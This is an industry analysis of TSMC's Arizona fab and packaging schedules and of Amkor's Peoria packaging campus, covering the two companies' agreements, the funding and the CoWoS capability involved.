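TSMC's wafer fabs in Phoenix are the best evidence of how well the company keeps to its American schedules. Names such as N4 and N3 refer to successive generations of chipmaking technology, from the 4 nm class down.

| Arizona wafer fab | Earlier targets for production | Latest position | Source for latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (N4) | 2024, then 2025 | In volume production since late 2024 | TSMC |
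| Second (N3) | 2026, then 2028 | Production due in the third quarter of 2027 | Wallstreetcn |
| Third (N2 and A16) | End of the decade | Target unchanged; equipment due to arrive in September 2027 | GeekRadar, Chen |
| Fourth | None published | Site preparation under way in July 2026 | Chen |
| Fifth | None published | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | GeekRadar |

TSMC has kept to schedule in Phoenix better than its reputation suggests. The first fab's delay drew wide attention in July 2023, when TSMC postponed production to 2025 and blamed a shortage of workers who could install chipmaking equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan, and the fab reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, the year originally planned. *TSMC speeds up Phoenix chip expansion* reported after the January call that the second fab will open about a year later than TSMC first intended, but earlier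 than the 2028 date it gave more recently. The delays came when TSMC lacked workers or saw no urgency. It has made up time when customers were pressing for capacity, as they are now.

Construction speed is a more serious concern. TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and took about three and a half years to reach volume production. At that pace, a packaging plant begun in April 2026 would open in late 2029 and miss Zhang's goal by most of a year. Packaging plants are simpler, though. TSMC broke ground in Chiayi in May 2024 and had started mass production there by July 2026, a little over two years later. If Phoenix could match Chiayi, the plant would open in mid-2028. Zhang's goal falls between these dates, so it is achievable, but only if TSMC builds faster in Arizona than it did the first time. It seems reasonable to expect first output around the end of 2028 and useful volume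 during 2029.

Permits no longer look like the main obstacle, because TSMC was applying for them in January and was building by April. Each later plant will need its own permits, however.

Equipment supply is harder to judge. In July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it planned far ahead with its suppliers. By October he acknowledged that equipment supply was tight. He was speaking about the whole company, and most of its budget goes to wafer fabs, which use different machines from a CoWoS line. But AP1 will also compete for equipment with TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan, where a new machine can start generating revenue sooner.

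Staffing could be the tightest constraint, given the shortage of skilled workers in 2023. TSMC Arizona had just over 3,500 employees in July 2026, up from about 3,000 in March 2025, and the company expects to have more than 18,000 people on site when the campus is complete. A local development council cited by TSMC counts some 140,000 jobs in the Phoenix area in occupations relevant to semiconductors, but few of those workers are likely to have run a CoWoS line, because Arizona has never had one. TSMC will probably have to send experienced packaging staff from Taiwan again, although it also needs them at home. Amkor will also be hiring for its own Arizona plant.

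Higher American costs are unlikely to stop the project. TSMC measures their effect through gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. In October Huang expected new overseas fabs to reduce that margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026, and by three or four points over the next several years as more American fabs start up. TSMC's forecast of 44% growth implies 2026 revenue of around $176 billion, so two points are worth about $3.5 billion. TSMC's gross margin was still 66.4% in the third quarter, up from 59.9% in 2025. The first Arizona fab was contributing to profits by July, according to Chen.

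Cost matters more for plants that TSMC hasn't started. If demand for AI chips weakened, the company could finish AP1 and put off AP2 without breaking a public commitment, since it has never given a date for AP2. But the 35% federal tax credit requires construction to begin by the end of 2026. AP1 appears to have met that deadline in April, while AP2 could miss it unless TSMC starts work within weeks or can treat the plant as part of a project already under way.

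## Amkor's Peoria campus and its contract with TSMC

TSMC plans to outsource some of the packaging of its Arizona chips. Amkor Technology, a packaging company based in Tempe, is building a campus in the Phoenix suburb of Peoria, and TSMC has agreed to buy services from it. Amkor expects to start production there in early 2028, up to a year ahead of TSMC's own goal of "before 2029".

Amkor packages and tests chips for the companies that design or make them, which makes it an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company). It is the largest OSAT with headquarters in the United States, but its existing factories are in Asia and Europe. Amkor's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, gives sales of $6.7 billion, of which Apple accounted for 30% and Qualcomm for 11%. Phones and tablets brought in 46% of sales and computing, which includes data centres, only 20%. Computing's share had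 risen to 26% by the third quarter of 2026, according to *What Does Amkor Do?* (Sean, 2026), an analysis of the company's latest filings.

### Why TSMC would buy packaging

TSMC signed its first Arizona agreement with Amkor in October 2024, before it had announced any packaging plants of its own in the state. It announced its own plants in March 2025 but still has reasons to use Amkor.

Amkor began construction before TSMC, in the second half of 2025 rather than 2026. It also offers a wider range of packaging, including types used for phone processors, and TSMC hasn't named those types for its Phoenix plant. Apple and Qualcomm, which buy chips from the Phoenix fab, are Amkor's two largest named customers, so Peoria is an obvious place to package those chips.

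TSMC probably has better uses for its money, too. In the third quarter of 2026, Amkor's gross margin was 18.3% and TSMC's was 66.4%. These figures cover each company's whole business, and CoWoS surely earns more than the average Amkor package. Even so, TSMC would give up little profit by leaving the simpler work to Amkor, and it could keep more of its staff and capital for wafer fabs.

### The two agreements

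TSMC and Amkor announced a memorandum of understanding on 4 October 2024 (TSMC, 2024). On 16 June 2026 they announced a longer-term agreement, but its public terms are less specific (Amkor, 2026).

| Clause | October 2024 memorandum | June 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Memorandum of understanding | Framework lasting ten years |
| What TSMC buys | "Turnkey" advanced packaging and test | Advanced packaging and test |
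| Where | Amkor's planned plant in Peoria | Arizona; no plant named |
| Technology | For the companies to define jointly, with InFO and CoWoS as examples | None named |
| Expanding capacity | No joint commitment | The companies will work together on it |
| Volume, price and minimum purchase | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The memorandum stated that TSMC "will contract" services from Amkor, but a memorandum of understanding usually records intentions, and this one left the companies to decide later which kinds of packaging Amkor would do. In April 2026, a year and a half after signing, TSMC was still exploring with Amkor how its customers could use the Peoria plant, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC targets 2029 advanced packaging plant in Arizona to support AI demand* (2026).

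The 2026 agreement commits the companies to work together for ten years. *TSMC, Amkor Form Packaging/Test Partnership* (LaPedus) quotes Amkor officials describing it as "a structured approach" to TSMC's purchases, with coordinated planning and expansion of capacity. *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026) also calls it an agreement to expand capacity jointly. TSMC has publicly promised to buy from Amkor, but has not specified an amount. Neither company has disclosed who will pay for the expansion, or what happens if TSMC orders less than Amkor has built for. The contract may well cover both points, since companies rarely publish such terms.

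The 2026 announcement also omits the word "turnkey", which would mean that Amkor receives a finished wafer and returns packaged, tested chips. Press releases are loosely written, so the omission may mean nothing, but by June 2026 TSMC was building its own CoWoS plant and had more reason than in 2024 to keep part of the process for itself.

Amkor can also get work from Phoenix without going through TSMC, because chip designers can hire a packaging company directly instead of having TSMC manage the whole process and subcontract the packaging. Nvidia seems to be preparing to do this. The $1.5 billion prepayment it promised Amkor, as Stanciuc reported in July, is part of a separate agreement between the two companies. Amkor expects to receive the money in 2027 and count it as revenue over five to ten years as it provides the services, according to StatementDog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a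 transcript and summary of Amkor's second-quarter earnings call.

### From a $2 billion plant to a $12 billion campus

The planned cost of Amkor's Peoria campus has grown about sixfold since 2024. In July of that year, the federal government offered support for a plant that would cost about $2 billion and employ 2,000 people. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with Amkor Technology* lists up to $400 million in direct funding and about $200 million in loans, and names TSMC, Apple and GlobalFoundries as companies that could have chips packaged there.

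The final award, signed in December 2024, was for up to $407 million in direct funding. Amkor disclosed in its first-quarter filing that it had received none of this money by the end of March 2026. The government pays as the company reaches construction and production milestones, and Amkor had been building for less than a year. GAO found that Commerce had by then paid out about 42% of the CHIPS programme's direct funding. GAO also reported that Commerce had renegotiated 14 companies' awards and that, when setting the size of a new award, it now considers whether the company will offer the government a stake.

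In August 2025 Amkor moved the project from its original 56-acre site to a 104-acre site elsewhere in Peoria. When it broke ground that October, it raised the planned investment to $7 billion. In May 2026 it bought another 67 acres next door. TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026) mentions the purchase, citing Reuters.

Phase 1 will have 33,000 m² of cleanroom. Amkor aims to finish construction by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. By its second-quarter call, the company was describing this phase as "fully committed", meaning customers had reserved all its planned capacity.

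On 8 September 2026 Amkor announced phase 2, which adds 60,000 m². It brings the planned investment to about $12 billion and the workforce to more than 3,500. Construction should begin in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029. Amkor has allowed at least six months between finishing phase 1 and starting production there. If phase 2 takes as long, nearly two-thirds of the campus's cleanroom won't start production until the second half of 2030.

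Amkor has not said how many wafers or packages either phase could handle. Cleanroom area is a poor guide to capacity because a CoWoS line, a phone-processor line and a test floor use space very differently. It is also unclear how much of the "fully committed" space is for AI chips, since some may be for Apple, and neither TSMC's share nor Nvidia's is public.

### How Amkor will pay for it

The campus is a very large project for Amkor. It will cost $12 billion, which is nearly twice the company's 2025 sales but only about a fifth of what TSMC plans to invest in 2026 alone. In the first nine months of 2026, Amkor's operations generated $868 million in cash, and it spent $1,237 million on plants and equipment.

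The federal grant covers little more than 3% of the new total. The 35% tax credit could be worth up to $4.2 billion if all the spending qualified, but phase 2 is due to start about a year after the credit's deadline for beginning construction. Amkor would need to treat phase 2, the larger part of the campus, as a continuation of the project it began in 2025, or go without the credit for that phase.

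Customers are therefore becoming an important source of money. In March 2026 Amkor expected about $300 million in advance payments over two years. By the end of September it expected about $1.9 billion within 12 months, and in October it signed a separate agreement worth about $1.3 billion in 2027, Sean reports. He warns that it is unclear from the filing whether the two sums should be added together. Some of the money may be for Asia, where Amkor has similar agreements, but the $1.9 billion probably includes Nvidia's prepayment. Amkor usually builds capacity without firm commitments from customers, so payments this large make the campus a safer investment than its earlier plants.

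In its October results, Amkor said it now expects capital spending of about $2.5 billion in 2026, the bottom of its earlier range of $2.5 billion to $3 billion. IT-Times' *Amkor Technology im Fokus* (2026) treated this as a cut in the forecast. The lower forecast isn't good evidence of a delay in Peoria, because it covers all of Amkor's factories and the company kept its late-2027 start for phase 2. Still, Amkor had spent only $553 million on the Arizona project by the end of September, under 5% of the planned total, so most of the work is still to come.

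### Who would do which part of CoWoS

TSMC and Amkor haven't announced whether Amkor will do all of CoWoS or only the final steps. If Amkor does only the final steps, TSMC will make the interposer and attach the dies to it, and Amkor will mount the resulting module on a substrate and test it. If Amkor does all of CoWoS, it will also attach the dies and perhaps make the interposer.

The choice matters most in 2028, because TSMC's Phoenix plant may not be ready to do the earlier steps until the end of that year. If Amkor does only the substrate step, Blackwell wafers would still have to be flown to Taiwan until then, and the modules would come back to Peoria to be finished. Amkor's earlier opening would then do little to reduce the dependence on Taiwan.

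Most public statements suggest the full version but don't confirm it. The 2024 memorandum named TSMC's CoWoS as a candidate and called the service turnkey. Commerce expected "full end-to-end" packaging in Peoria using 2.5D technology, a general industry term for placing dies side by side on an interposer. Amkor says the campus will include wafer bumping, wafer probing, assembly and test. Bumping adds tiny solder contacts to a wafer, and probing tests its dies before they are cut apart. A plant that only mounted finished modules would need neither, but ordinary flip-chip packaging needs both, so their inclusion doesn't prove that Amkor will do interposer work. ESM China, a trade publication that TrendForce cites, expects Amkor to package and test high-end chips made in the region, but doesn't say which steps it would do.

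Amkor has experience with this kind of packaging. Its annual report describes packages that combine graphics processors and HBM on a silicon interposer, broadly as CoWoS-S does. Amkor also offers high-density fan-out, which does without a full silicon interposer, much like CoWoS-R. According to StatementDog, Amkor said on its second-quarter call that it expected four 2.5D products and four high-density fan-out products to reach volume production during 2026. The largest was a data-centre CPU, which began ramping up in the second quarter. Two of the 2.5D products had not begun ramping up by the end of the third quarter.

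Amkor seems to lack experience producing CoWoS-L, the version that Nvidia needs, in volume. Amkor has its own technology for the silicon bridges, but according to StatementDog's summary of the call, it will reach volume production only after 2028. TSMC could fill the gap by transferring its own process and training Amkor's engineers, and Nvidia's prepayment gives both companies a reason to try. Neither has announced such a transfer.

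Amkor lists copper hybrid bonding, the technique behind SoIC, among the technologies it is still developing. TSMC would therefore still need to stack the dies for AMD's MI455X, whichever later steps Amkor handled.

Amkor's Peoria campus will probably start with phone processors and the kinds of 2.5D and fan-out packages that Amkor already makes in Asia, then add substrate mounting and testing for CoWoS once TSMC's plant is running. Amkor could have a complete CoWoS-L line there in early 2028, but it would have to master a difficult process in a new factory with a mostly new workforce.

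### Amkor's own warning

Both the June and September announcements carry a warning that Amkor may not build the campus on the expected timeline, at the expected cost or to the expected specifications, "or at all". American companies routinely attach such language to forecasts to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it doesn't mean that Amkor expects to fail. But the risks are real, because Amkor is also expanding in South Korea, where it has its main research centre, and in Vietnam, Portugal and Taiwan. In Arizona it must hire thousands of people while TSMC is recruiting in the same city.

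Amkor told investors to expect low utilisation in Arizona at first, which would reduce its profit margins in 2027 and 2028. Early 2028 is therefore best read as the date of the first shipments, rather than of full output. Low utilisation is compatible with phase 1 being fully committed, because customers can reserve capacity long before Amkor installs the machines and gets their approval for its products.

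### ASE's response

The 2026 agreement puts pressure on ASE, the Taiwanese company that leads the OSAT industry. Nine days after the announcement, *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that ASE was hurrying to add capacity and that investors were watching for a shift in market share between ASE and Amkor.

ASE could still win packaging work in Arizona. Nvidia named ASE's subsidiary SPIL as a packaging partner there alongside Amkor in April 2025, and nothing TSMC or Amkor has published makes their agreement exclusive. But Amkor has a site under construction, a ten-year framework with TSMC and a large prepayment from Nvidia. A rival that started building in Arizona now would struggle to open before 2029, even at the pace Amkor has planned for phase 1.
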